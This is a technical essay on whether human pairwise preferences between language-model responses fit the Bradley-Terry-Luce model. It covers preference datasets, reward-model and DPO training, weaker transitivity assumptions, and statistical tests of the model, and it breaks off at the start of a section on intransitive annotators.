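# Do human preferences between language model outputs fit a Bradley-Terry-Luce or low-rank model?

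## Preference data and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

For many prompts given to a language model, such as a request for a story or for advice, no program can check whether the response is good, so developers ask people to compare responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and thousands of these picks make up a preference dataset. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which scores a response given its prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Public leaderboards use the same kind of data to rank language models.

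Both uses need a rule for turning choices into scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It gives each item a single score and sets the log-odds that one item beats another (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of winning to its probability of losing) equal to the difference between their scores. This is a strong assumption about how people choose, and it may be false. A richer model may fit better, such as a low-rank model, which describes each item by a few numbers.

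### What a record contains

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 records. Each record holds a prompt, often with earlier turns of the conversation, and responses from two different language models. Three to five annotators independently rate each pair of responses from −3, where the first is much better, to 3, where the second is much better. The scale has no zero, but an annotator can mark both responses as invalid.

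The team then merges these judgments into one label. It discards a record if any annotator found neither response valid. Otherwise it keeps the three scores that agree most, discards the record if they lie more than two points apart, and rounds their average. Scores of +1, +1 and −1, for example, average to a third, which rounds to 0, and the team leaves records labelled 0 out of reward-model training. In an earlier dataset of the same series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 22% of the records were labelled 0, and agreement between the raw scores was only moderate (0.489, where 1 is perfect). In the later dataset, agreement after cleaning is 0.890. A reward model therefore learns from preferences that are much more consistent than the annotators' original judgments.

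Other projects collect rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them in as separate records, so the team averaged the loss over all pairs from one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the averaging also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the fit. Rankings are limited as evidence about how people choose because they cannot record cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

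On Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. Besides picking a winner, the visitor can vote "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). In a log of 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, counted ties in 35% of the votes between models from different developers. The basic BTL model doesn't allow ties, so an analyst has to drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or use an extension such as Roger Davidson's of 1970, which adds a parameter for how likely ties are.

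### The formula and the fit

Write $s_A$ for the score of item A. The BTL probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and taking log-odds of both sides gives the simpler form

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B.$$

The quantity $e^{s_A}$ is the strength of item A, and the odds of A over B are the ratio of the two strengths. These odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

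BTL is appealing because it needs few parameters. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own win rate, and BTL models all of these rates with $n-1$ free scores. The Arena log that Bakshi and colleagues used covers 129 models, which makes 8,256 possible pairs and 128 free scores.

To fit the scores, an analyst chooses the values that make the observed choices most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$, the log-likelihood to maximise is

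$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

If A beats B in 60 of 90 comparisons and there are no other items, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\log 2$, about 0.69. An item that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit.

At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual number of wins. If the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the scores depend on the data only through these totals. Hamilton and colleagues give the following argument. If we reverse three results in a log of comparisons so that A now beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each item gains one win and loses another, so the fitted scores don't change. A log full of cycles can therefore produce the same scores as a log with none, so sensible scores are not evidence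 that the model is true.

### The product rule

What BTL adds to a mere ranking is a constraint on any three items. Since log-odds add along a chain, odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}.$$

Suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1. Under BTL, they must then prefer A to C by 4 to 1, which is 80% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 70% of the time, BTL is false, even though the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C and A's lead over C is wider than its lead over B. BTL can therefore fail without a cycle and without violating any of the weaker conditions known as stochastic transitivity.

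Conversely, if the product rule holds for every three items and no item always beats another, then BTL scores exist. Each item's score is its log-odds of beating a fixed reference item, which can be any item in the set. The log-odds of A over B then equal the log-odds of A over the reference plus those of the reference over B, which is $s_A - s_B$. The product rule and BTL are therefore equivalent for pairwise choices. I. J. Good used the rule to derive the model in 1955.

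### Luce's axiom and hidden utilities

Why should anyone expect choices to obey such a rule? There are two classical answers.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, started in 1959 from choices among any number of options. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ from the full menu $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability of choosing it from a smaller menu $S$. Luce's choice axiom is

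$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

In other words, removing options doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining ones. If people choose among three responses with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, then when the third is removed, they must choose between the other two at odds of 5 to 3, or 62.5% to 37.5%. BTL follows if we take $p_T(i)$ as the strength of option $i$ and let $S$ contain two options.

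Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example about music recordings, which later writers retold with buses. A traveller is equally likely to take the car or a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets a third. One would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. Much of the trouble with BTL comes from near-copies like these. However, the objection involves a choice among three options, and Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues point out that its votes can test the product rule but not the full axiom. People could obey BTL on every pair and still violate the axiom when choosing from larger sets.

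The other derivation is older. L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each item has a true value which a person perceives with error. In any one comparison the person perceives $U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$ for each item and picks the item with the larger $U$. Thurstone took the errors to be normal. With independent errors of standard deviation $\tau$, this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

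where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. To get BTL exactly, one replaces the normal errors with independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities; the difference of two such errors has a logistic distribution, and $\sigma$ is its distribution function. W. A. Thompson and J. Singh supplied a psychological story for this in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its error is roughly normal, and if it is the largest of them, its error is typically Gumbel.

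BTL and Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors, give similar predictions for close contests but differ more for lopsided ones. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, BTL predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 80.5%. If the first two win rates are instead 90%, the predicted odds that A beats C are 81 to 1 under BTL and about 190 to 1 under Thurstone's model. Both models also assume that errors are independent and have the same spread for every item, which is more questionable than the choice of curve. If two responses share part of their error, that part cancels when a person compares them, and the better response wins more often than the scores imply.

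### How reward models and leaderboards use it

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function $r_\theta(x, y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)\right],$$

with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is the BTL likelihood again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common one for reward models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a recent example: its developers took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear layer that outputs one number, and trained it on human preference pairs in a single pass through the data.

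The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the version they started with. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution of this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the trained one. The size of a reward gap matters here, and not just its sign. If two responses are equally likely at the start and people prefer one by 2 to 1, the trained model produces it twice as often when $\beta = 1$, and 1,024 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. An error in the log-odds can thus change the trained model a great deal even where the order of the responses is right.

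Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, does not train a separate reward model. It solves the equation above for $r$ and substitutes the result into the BTL formula. The solution includes an unknown term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels because BTL uses only the difference in reward between two outputs. DPO therefore relies on the BTL assumption as much as a reward model does.

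One reason leaderboards use BTL is that it accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas an average win rate is inflated by weak ones, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains. This matters on Arena because it shows new and leading models more often than others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page of April 2026, states that the fit reweights the votes to correct for this. Chiang and colleagues defined a model's score as its coefficient in the best-fitting BTL model, whatever process generated the votes. Their error bars stay valid even if the votes don't follow BTL, but they don't show what the score measures in that case.

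Arena still ranks models this way, with additions. LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, has an extension for features of the context, which the site uses to adjust for style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added corrections on 12 May 2026 for two biases in votes from a new format. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. Each correction shifts the log-odds of a vote but still leaves each model with a single score.

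### Models or responses, one annotator or many

So far, A, B and C could be any items, and the chooser could be anyone. Claims that BTL "fits human preferences" often don't specify the items or the people, but whether the model fits can depend on either.

On a leaderboard the items are whole language models, and each win rate pools votes across whatever prompts people wrote, whereas for a reward model the items are single responses to one prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 136,000 comparisons among 53 models in one Arena release. It lists 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training assistants, so the average response there appears in only one comparison. Arena's votes therefore form many chains on which to check the product rule, while HH-RLHF has almost none. A reward model can be trained without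 such chains only because one function scores every response.

Pooling can destroy the BTL structure. Imagine three models that meet equally often on three kinds of prompt, with BTL exactly true within each kind:

| Prompts | Strengths of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9, 3, 1 | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Fiction | 1, 9, 3 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Advice | 3, 1, 9 | 75% | 10% | 75% |
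| All together | no scores fit | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The pooled votes form a cycle, although the votes for each kind of prompt do not. The same arithmetic applies if the first three rows represent three annotators judging the same three responses, so the pooled votes violate BTL even though each annotator's votes fit it.

A good fit to the pooled votes is also weak evidence that BTL describes individual annotators. Suppose half the annotators always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half always prefer the reverse. Every pooled win rate is then 50%, so BTL with three equal scores fits perfectly, even though it describes none of the annotators. A less contrived case comes from the hidden-utility derivation. If each person draws the Gumbel errors once and keeps them fixed, the population obeys BTL exactly, but each person gives the same answer every time. A small score gap in this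 population reflects disagreement between people, but the BTL formula cannot distinguish that from indecision within a single annotator.

Merging labels can also produce data that departs from BTL, even when every annotator fits the model perfectly. Suppose each annotator independently follows the 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 pattern from above, and a project records the majority label of three annotators. The recorded odds become 2.9 to 1, 2.9 to 1 and 8.6 to 1, whereas the product rule requires the last to be 8.2 to 1, a small discrepancy.

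There is some direct evidence that it matters whether choices are pooled over prompts or analyzed within each prompt, though it comes from language model judges, not people. Bakshi and colleagues had four such judges choose among three answers to each of 200 prompts. They tested whether replacing one answer with a near-copy of another changed the odds between the other two, which should stay the same under Luce's axiom. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

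Nobody can run the same check on Arena's human votes, because each prompt there gets only one judgment. Individual voters are nearly as hard to study, because the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe contain about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis that their Arena findings extend to reward models.

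## What would count as evidence against the model

HelpSteer3-Preference could not have provided evidence against BTL, whatever its annotators chose. It has one pair of responses per prompt, and BTL can match any win rate between 0% and 100% for a single pair, given suitable scores for the two responses. Evidence against the model has to come from combinations of choices that the model rules out, and many datasets lack the comparisons needed to observe them.

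How badly the model fails also matters. If each response can still be given one score, and BTL is only using the wrong curve to turn score differences into choice probabilities, a developer can change the curve. That won't help if people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can rank each response above the next in a cycle.

### Weaker assumptions than BTL

BTL belongs to a family of models in which each item has one score and only differences between scores matter:

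$$P(i \succ j) = F(s_i - s_j),$$

where $F$ is a rising function with $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$. These are additive models. BTL takes $F$ to be the logistic function $\sigma$, and Thurstone's model takes a normal distribution function.

Stochastic transitivity drops the scores and keeps an ordering. Take any three items for which $P(A \succ B)$ and $P(B \succ C)$ are both at least ½. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

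$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\},$$

moderate stochastic transitivity replaces the maximum with the minimum, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that $P(A \succ C) \ge \tfrac12$. Every additive model is strongly transitive, because A's lead over C is the sum of two leads and $F$ rises.

Suppose that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The assumptions then differ in what they allow for A against C:

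| Assumption | P(A beats C) |
|---|---|
| BTL | exactly 81.8% |
| Thurstone's model | exactly 82.3% |
| Additive, with $F$ unknown | more than 75% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| No restriction | anything |

BTL and Thurstone's model are two special cases of an additive model. From the additive row down, each assumption implies the next.

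Preferences can satisfy strong transitivity and still violate BTL. For example, an annotator might always notice which response is better but pick the worse one by mistake a quarter of the time, however large the difference. The better response then wins 75% of the time in every pair. These choices are strongly transitive, but with odds of 3 to 1 between neighbouring responses in a ranking of three, BTL requires the best to beat the worst at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If the three pairs get equal numbers of votes, the best-fitting BTL scores predict 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for the outer pair, instead of 75% for all three.

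Win rates among only three items can't distinguish strong transitivity from an additive model whose $F$ is unknown, except in borderline cases like this one. If A's win rate over C is above the other two, some rising curve passes through all three. Win rates among four items can distinguish them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that if people prefer item 1 to item 2 more strongly than item 3 to item 4, an additive model requires them to prefer 1 to 3 more strongly than 2 to 4. This follows from adding $s_2 - s_3$ to both sides of $s_1 - s_2 > s_3 - s_4$.

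Their counterexample has four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the gap is at least 10, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some error. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of choices and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%. Under an additive model, car 1 would therefore beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4, but the rates are 87.5% and 100%. The choices are strongly transitive, yet no additive model fits them, whatever curve it uses to turn score differences into probabilities. The same could plausibly happen with responses if annotators choose by style unless one response contains a glaring error.

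Shah and colleagues prove that some strongly transitive tables of win rates stay a fixed distance away from every additive model, however many items there are. They also cite experiments on human choice in which the standard additive models failed but strong transitivity usually held. Even when BTL is false, assuming strong transitivity lets a statistician estimate a full table of win rates almost as accurately as assuming an additive model would. In the worst case, assuming only moderate or weak transitivity is hardly better than assuming nothing.

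### How many checks a dataset allows

Picture each item as a point and draw a line between two items if anyone compared them. The points fall into one or more connected groups. The number of independent checks on BTL is

$$\text{checks} = \text{compared pairs} - \text{items} + \text{connected groups}.$$

Suppose we add the lines between compared items one at a time. A line that joins two separate groups doesn't test BTL, because we can shift all the scores in one group to match the new win rate. A line within a group closes a loop, and the existing scores already fix the log-odds for that pair, so BTL makes a prediction that can fail. Connecting the items in a group takes one line fewer than the number of items, and each additional line tests BTL.

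| Design | Compared pairs | Items | Groups | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Four responses in a chain | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Four responses in a ring | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four responses, all pairs | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nine responses, all pairs | 36 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| 129 language models, all pairs | 8,256 | 129 | 1 | 8,128 |

Four responses form four triangles, but if the product rule holds for any three of them, it also holds for the fourth, so only three checks are independent. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) show that their statistical test has the same number of degrees of freedom. They also prove that the test statistic is always zero when the comparisons contain no loop.

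More votes on the same pairs don't help. They show how much annotators disagree, but they add no checks.

Data with a single pair per prompt can test only the form of the reward function. Suppose a developer assumes that reward increases linearly with length, and finds that people prefer 200 words to 100 by 2 to 1. They should then prefer 300 words to 200 by 2 to 1 on another prompt. If they are indifferent instead, the linear assumption is wrong, but the data are still consistent with BTL, because a curved function of length fits both results.

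The same reasoning limits what we can learn by comparing two neural networks. Suppose a network that reads both responses together predicts held-out choices better than a reward model that scores them separately. If the data has only one pair per prompt, some assignment of scores would still match every win rate, even though the reward model failed to learn it. High accuracy for the reward model is equally weak evidence for BTL, because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score.

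### Cycles among single votes

Even one vote per pair can be informative if the votes form triangles. Let three independent votes decide A against B, B against C and C against A, with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$ that the first-named item wins. The votes form a cycle in one direction with probability $pqr$ and in the other with probability $(1-p)(1-q)(1-r)$. By the product rule, the three odds multiply to 1 under BTL:

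$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{r}{1-r} = 1.$$

The two directions are therefore equally likely. Since the two probabilities are equal, their sum is twice the square root of their product:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,r(1-r)} \le 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{64}} = \tfrac14.$$

If three outputs are compared in pairs, with one vote per pair, BTL implies that the votes form a cycle at most 25% of the time. The rate reaches 25% only when every vote is equally likely to go either way. With odds of 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, it is 17.8%. A few cycles in a dataset are therefore expected under BTL and are not evidence against it.

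The 25% ceiling holds under moderate transitivity as well as under BTL. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and suppose $p \ge q \ge \tfrac12$. Moderate transitivity gives $r \le 1-q$. The total probability of a cycle never falls as $r$ rises, so it is largest at $r = 1-q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$, which is at most a quarter. Under weak transitivity the ceiling is 50%, reached when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A against C is a coin toss. A cycle rate above 25% would therefore be evidence of a serious failure of BTL, but a rate below 25% would be only weak evidence for it.

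Comparing how often cycles run in each direction is a more sensitive test than the overall cycle rate. The annotator who errs a quarter of the time produces cycles in 18.8% of triples, well below the 25% ceiling, but three times as many run from A to B to C and back to A as run the other way. In the earlier example of pooled prompts, three models each beat the next 53.3% of the time in a circle, which gives a cycle rate of 25.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the excess over 25% in a one-sided 5% test, an analyst would need about 100,000 sets of three votes. Comparing the two directions would take about 600 sets, and estimating the three win rates and applying the product rule would take about 460 votes per pair.

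Comparing the two cycle directions requires labels that don't depend on the votes. This is simple when A, B and C are language models. When they are responses to a different prompt each time, the labels are arbitrary, and if the analyst assigns them at random, the two directions are equally likely even if BTL is false. To avoid this problem, the analyst can collect two independent votes per pair, split the six votes on each triple into two sets with one vote per pair, and keep the triples where both sets form a cycle. Under BTL, the two cycles agree in direction half the time. If the product rule fails for some of the triples, they agree more often. For the annotator with the constant error rate, they would agree 62.5% of the time, but only 3.5% of triples would yield two cycles. Detecting the difference from 50% would take roughly 2,750 triples, or 16,500 votes.

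All of these calculations assume independent votes. An annotator who sees the three pairs in succession may remember the earlier answers and avoid contradicting them, which lowers the cycle rate. When a different annotator judges each pair, disagreement between them can produce a cycle even if each one has a consistent ranking.

### Why ranked lists cannot show cycles

By the count above, a ranked list of nine responses, the longest in InstructGPT's data, allows 28 checks. But a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the pairs from one list can't form a cycle, whatever the annotators prefer. With four responses, rankings can produce only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of winners across the six pairs. Labels that developers compute from a separate rating of each response have the same limitation.

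Ranking can also distort the win rates. Suppose an annotator ranks responses A, B and C by judging each pair, and the judgments fit BTL exactly, with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 4 to 1 for A over C. The form can't record a cycle, so the annotator starts again whenever the three judgments form one. Discarding the cycles changes the odds to 2.36 to 1, 2.36 to 1 and 6.4 to 1. Under BTL, the odds for A over C should be the product of the other two, about 5.6 to 1, so the recorded labels violate BTL even though the original judgments fit it. This depends on how people build a ranking. If they pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and follow Luce's axiom at each step, the pairs obey BTL exactly.

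Rankings are still useful when many people rank the same responses, because an analyst can check whether the pooled win rates obey the product rule. Rankings cannot show whether any one person's choices are transitive, and with only one ranking per prompt there are no pooled win rates to check.

### Formal tests of BTL

A standard goodness-of-fit test works when there are few items and many votes. The analyst fits BTL, compares actual with expected wins for each pair, and tests the total discrepancy against a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs minus the number of free scores in the model. Suppose 100 people vote on each pair of three responses, and the better response in each pair gets 75 votes. The test statistic is 7.7, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the test rejects BTL.

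An older approach, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940, takes the majority winner of each pair and counts the triples that form cycles. This discards the margins, which makes the test much less sensitive. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten graded comparisons per pair and added a cyclic component to two triples. The Kendall–Smith test detected the departure in 8% of runs, while a test based on the gap between each pair's average and its fitted value detected it in 82%. Singh and Davidov's theory is for graded comparisons, such as HelpSteer3's ratings from −3 to 3, and its null hypothesis is that the average rating of each pair is the difference between the two items' scores. Because this hypothesis concerns ratings and not win rates, ratings could satisfy it in a population whose choices violate BTL.

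Chi-square approximations become unreliable when there are many items and few votes for each pair. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, designed a test for this case. They measure a table of win rates $P$ by its distance to the nearest BTL table,

$$\frac{1}{n} \min_{B \in \text{BTL}} \lVert P - B \rVert_F,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. When people compare all pairs, this is the typical error, in probability, of the best BTL approximation. The null hypothesis is that the distance is zero, and the alternative is that it is at least some $\varepsilon$.

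The test first estimates the strengths with a random walk. The walk moves from its current item to another item more often if the other item wins more of the comparisons between the two. If BTL is true, the long-run share of time $\pi_i$ that the walk spends at item $i$ is proportional to that item's strength. BTL then implies $(\pi_i + \pi_j)\,P(i \succ j) = \pi_i$ for every pair, so the test sums the squared differences between the two sides.

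Squaring an observed win rate overestimates the square of the true win rate on average, because of noise. Makur and Singh instead use the fraction of pairs of votes in which $i$ won both, which is correct on average. This requires at least two votes per compared pair.

With $k$ votes on every pair, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, and no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If each item is compared with only $d$ others, the same bound means that the test can detect a typical discrepancy of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$ per compared pair, where $dk$ is the number of votes that involve one item. The proof requires the comparisons to be well spread, with roughly equal numbers of opponents for each item and no bottlenecks between groups. A random selection of pairs meets this condition if each item is compared with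 somewhat more than $\log n$ others. The proof also requires win rates that stay away from 0% and 100%. No test can check the model on pairs that nobody compared, because any win rate for those pairs is compatible with the data.

Even if a dataset passes a test of BTL, its BTL ranking can be misleading, because a departure near the limit of detection can be large enough to change the order of items. Makur and Singh construct tables whose distance from BTL shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as the detection limit when $k$ is fixed. In these tables, the BTL ranking reverses two items relative to their Borda scores, which are their average probabilities of beating the others.

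Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to other additive models if the analyst specifies $F$. Their test fits the scores to half of the votes and measures the discrepancy on the other half, so that the same noise doesn't enter both steps. The guarantee requires at least four votes per pair. To find the cutoff in practice, they simulate many datasets from the model under test and take the 95th percentile of the statistic. When every pair has votes, the detection limit again scales as $1/\sqrt{nk}$. For sparse designs such as a single ring, the best known upper and lower bounds on this limit still differ, so nobody knows how small a departure the test can detect. Rejecting both the logistic and the normal curve would not rule out every additive model, because $F$ could have another shape.

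Both of these tests can reject BTL because of the order in which answers are shown, even when scores are not the problem. The tests can treat "A shown first" and "B shown first" as different comparisons, and BTL makes no allowance for order. Makur and Singh keep the order of the answers when they apply the 2025 test to Chatbot Arena votes, where departures from BTL become marked at around 20 models. A preference for the answer on the left could therefore contribute to these departures. An analyst can test the scores alone by randomising the order and pooling the two versions, or by adding a term for position.

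Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove lower bounds on the amount of data that any test needs. Testing Luce's axiom on menus of all sizes takes a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of items. The number of menus also grows exponentially, and ten items already make 1,013 menus of two or more. Testing only the choices between pairs takes on the order of $n/\delta^2$ votes in total, where $\delta$ is the size of the departure from the axiom. With about $n^2k$ votes in total, this is equivalent to the $1/\sqrt{nk}$ limit. The test is therefore feasible in principle for reward models, which use only pairs.

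The bounds concern departures spread over the whole table. A test of overall fit will miss violations confined to a few triples among a great many items. In the setting of Singh and Davidov, this happens when the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items. It works better to name the suspect items in advance and test only those. Restricting the test can also help when some pairs have many more comparisons than others. In one of their simulations, some pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and most had two or three. A test on all pairs detected the departure in 11% of runs, while a test on only the pairs with 20 comparisons detected it in 69%. The restricted test did better because the departure lay among the well-sampled pairs, and the pairs it left out added only noise.

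### Testing for transitivity itself

BTL, or another additive model, is the null hypothesis in all of these tests. A test on a small dataset will usually fail to reject it, which is not evidence that the model is true. The same applies to the usual tests of transitivity.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, a paper of September 2026, reverses the roles. The null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence that the items have a ranking. For each triple, the test measures how badly the votes fit a cycle in each direction. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of $n$ votes for one side of a pair, and a cycle would require that side to win at least half the time, the penalty is zero when $\hat p \ge \tfrac12$ and otherwise

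$$2n\left[\hat p \log(2\hat p) + (1-\hat p)\log(2 - 2\hat p)\right].$$

For each triple and direction, the total is the sum of the penalties for the three pairs. The test statistic is the smallest of these totals, so one low total is enough to prevent rejection. The 5% critical value is about 4.23.

Suppose 100 people vote on each pair, and A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40 and A beats C by 70 to 30. Only the last result contradicts a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and its penalty is 16.5. The first two results contradict the opposite cycle, with penalties of about 4.0 each. The test statistic is the smaller total, 8.1, which is large enough to conclude that the choices are transitive. If the results had been 55 to 45, 55 to 45 and 60 to 40, the statistic would have been 2.0. The votes would still have favored the order A, B, C, but too weakly to establish it.

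The critical value is the same for any number of items, but large problems still aren't easy, because every triple has to clear it. Toyoda ran simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 votes per pair. In the hardest case for the null hypothesis, the false rejection rate stayed close to 5%. The chance of confirming a true ranking rose with the number of votes and with the margins, which ranged from 55% to 65%. An earlier test by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier was generally more powerful at 55%, but it assumes that no pair is close to even, and its false rejection rate far exceeded 5% when some pairs were close to even.

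If each of three items wins 55% of votes against any item ranked below it, and the observed shares match the true ones, the statistic reaches 4.23 at about 420 votes per pair. It takes about 105 votes per pair at 60% and about 46 at 65%. Random variation would leave the statistic below 4.23 in roughly half of such datasets, so a reliable test needs more votes. Close calls between good responses are common in preference data and are the hardest cases to confirm.

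Toyoda's theory requires independent votes, with the same number for every pair. Extending it to uneven or incomplete designs is an open problem, so it cannot be applied directly to most existing preference data. Toyoda also leaves for future work a test that would confirm strong transitivity.

### What annotators would have to do

A dataset for testing BTL on single responses would differ considerably from one meant for training. Each prompt would need at least three responses, preferably four or more, and people would need to compare every pair or at least enough pairs to form loops. Each pair would need several votes. Two are enough in principle when there are many items or prompts, but confirming transitivity for a particular set of responses takes dozens or hundreds per pair.

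The votes would have to be separate judgments and not parts of a ranking. Placing other prompts between pairs from the same prompt would make it harder for annotators to remember their earlier choices. The project should choose the pairs before seeing any results, because the tests by Makur and Singh assume a fixed set of comparisons. It should also randomise which response comes first. The annotators for every pair should come from the same pool, since otherwise a difference between groups could look like a violation of the product rule. Testing whether an individual's choices fit BTL would require that person to judge each pair many times, and it is hard to see how those judgments could be independent.

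Researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle ties. Requiring raters to pick one output gives the cleanest data for testing win rates. Dropping ties afterwards limits the data to choices by people who had a preference, and counting a tie as half a win breaks the assumption that each vote is a yes-or-no result.

Collecting this evidence would take no more judgments than developers already collect. HelpSteer3-Preference contains at least 120,000, counting three for each of its roughly 40,000 records. The same number would cover 100 votes on all six pairs of four responses to 200 prompts, and would give 600 independent checks of the model instead of none. But training data from 200 prompts would be far less varied than data from 40,000, so a developer who wants the best reward model has little reason to collect data that could test its central assumption.

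## Whether human choices between responses are transitive

A person with firm opinions about three responses can still choose among them in a cycle. Suppose an annotator cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, and rates three responses to one prompt from 1 to 3 on each:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator who picks whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, tone and brevity can make intransitive choices. If A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone, the annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores, one per response, can fit these choices, even though the annotator makes no mistakes and never changes their mind.

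### How one annotator could produce a cycle

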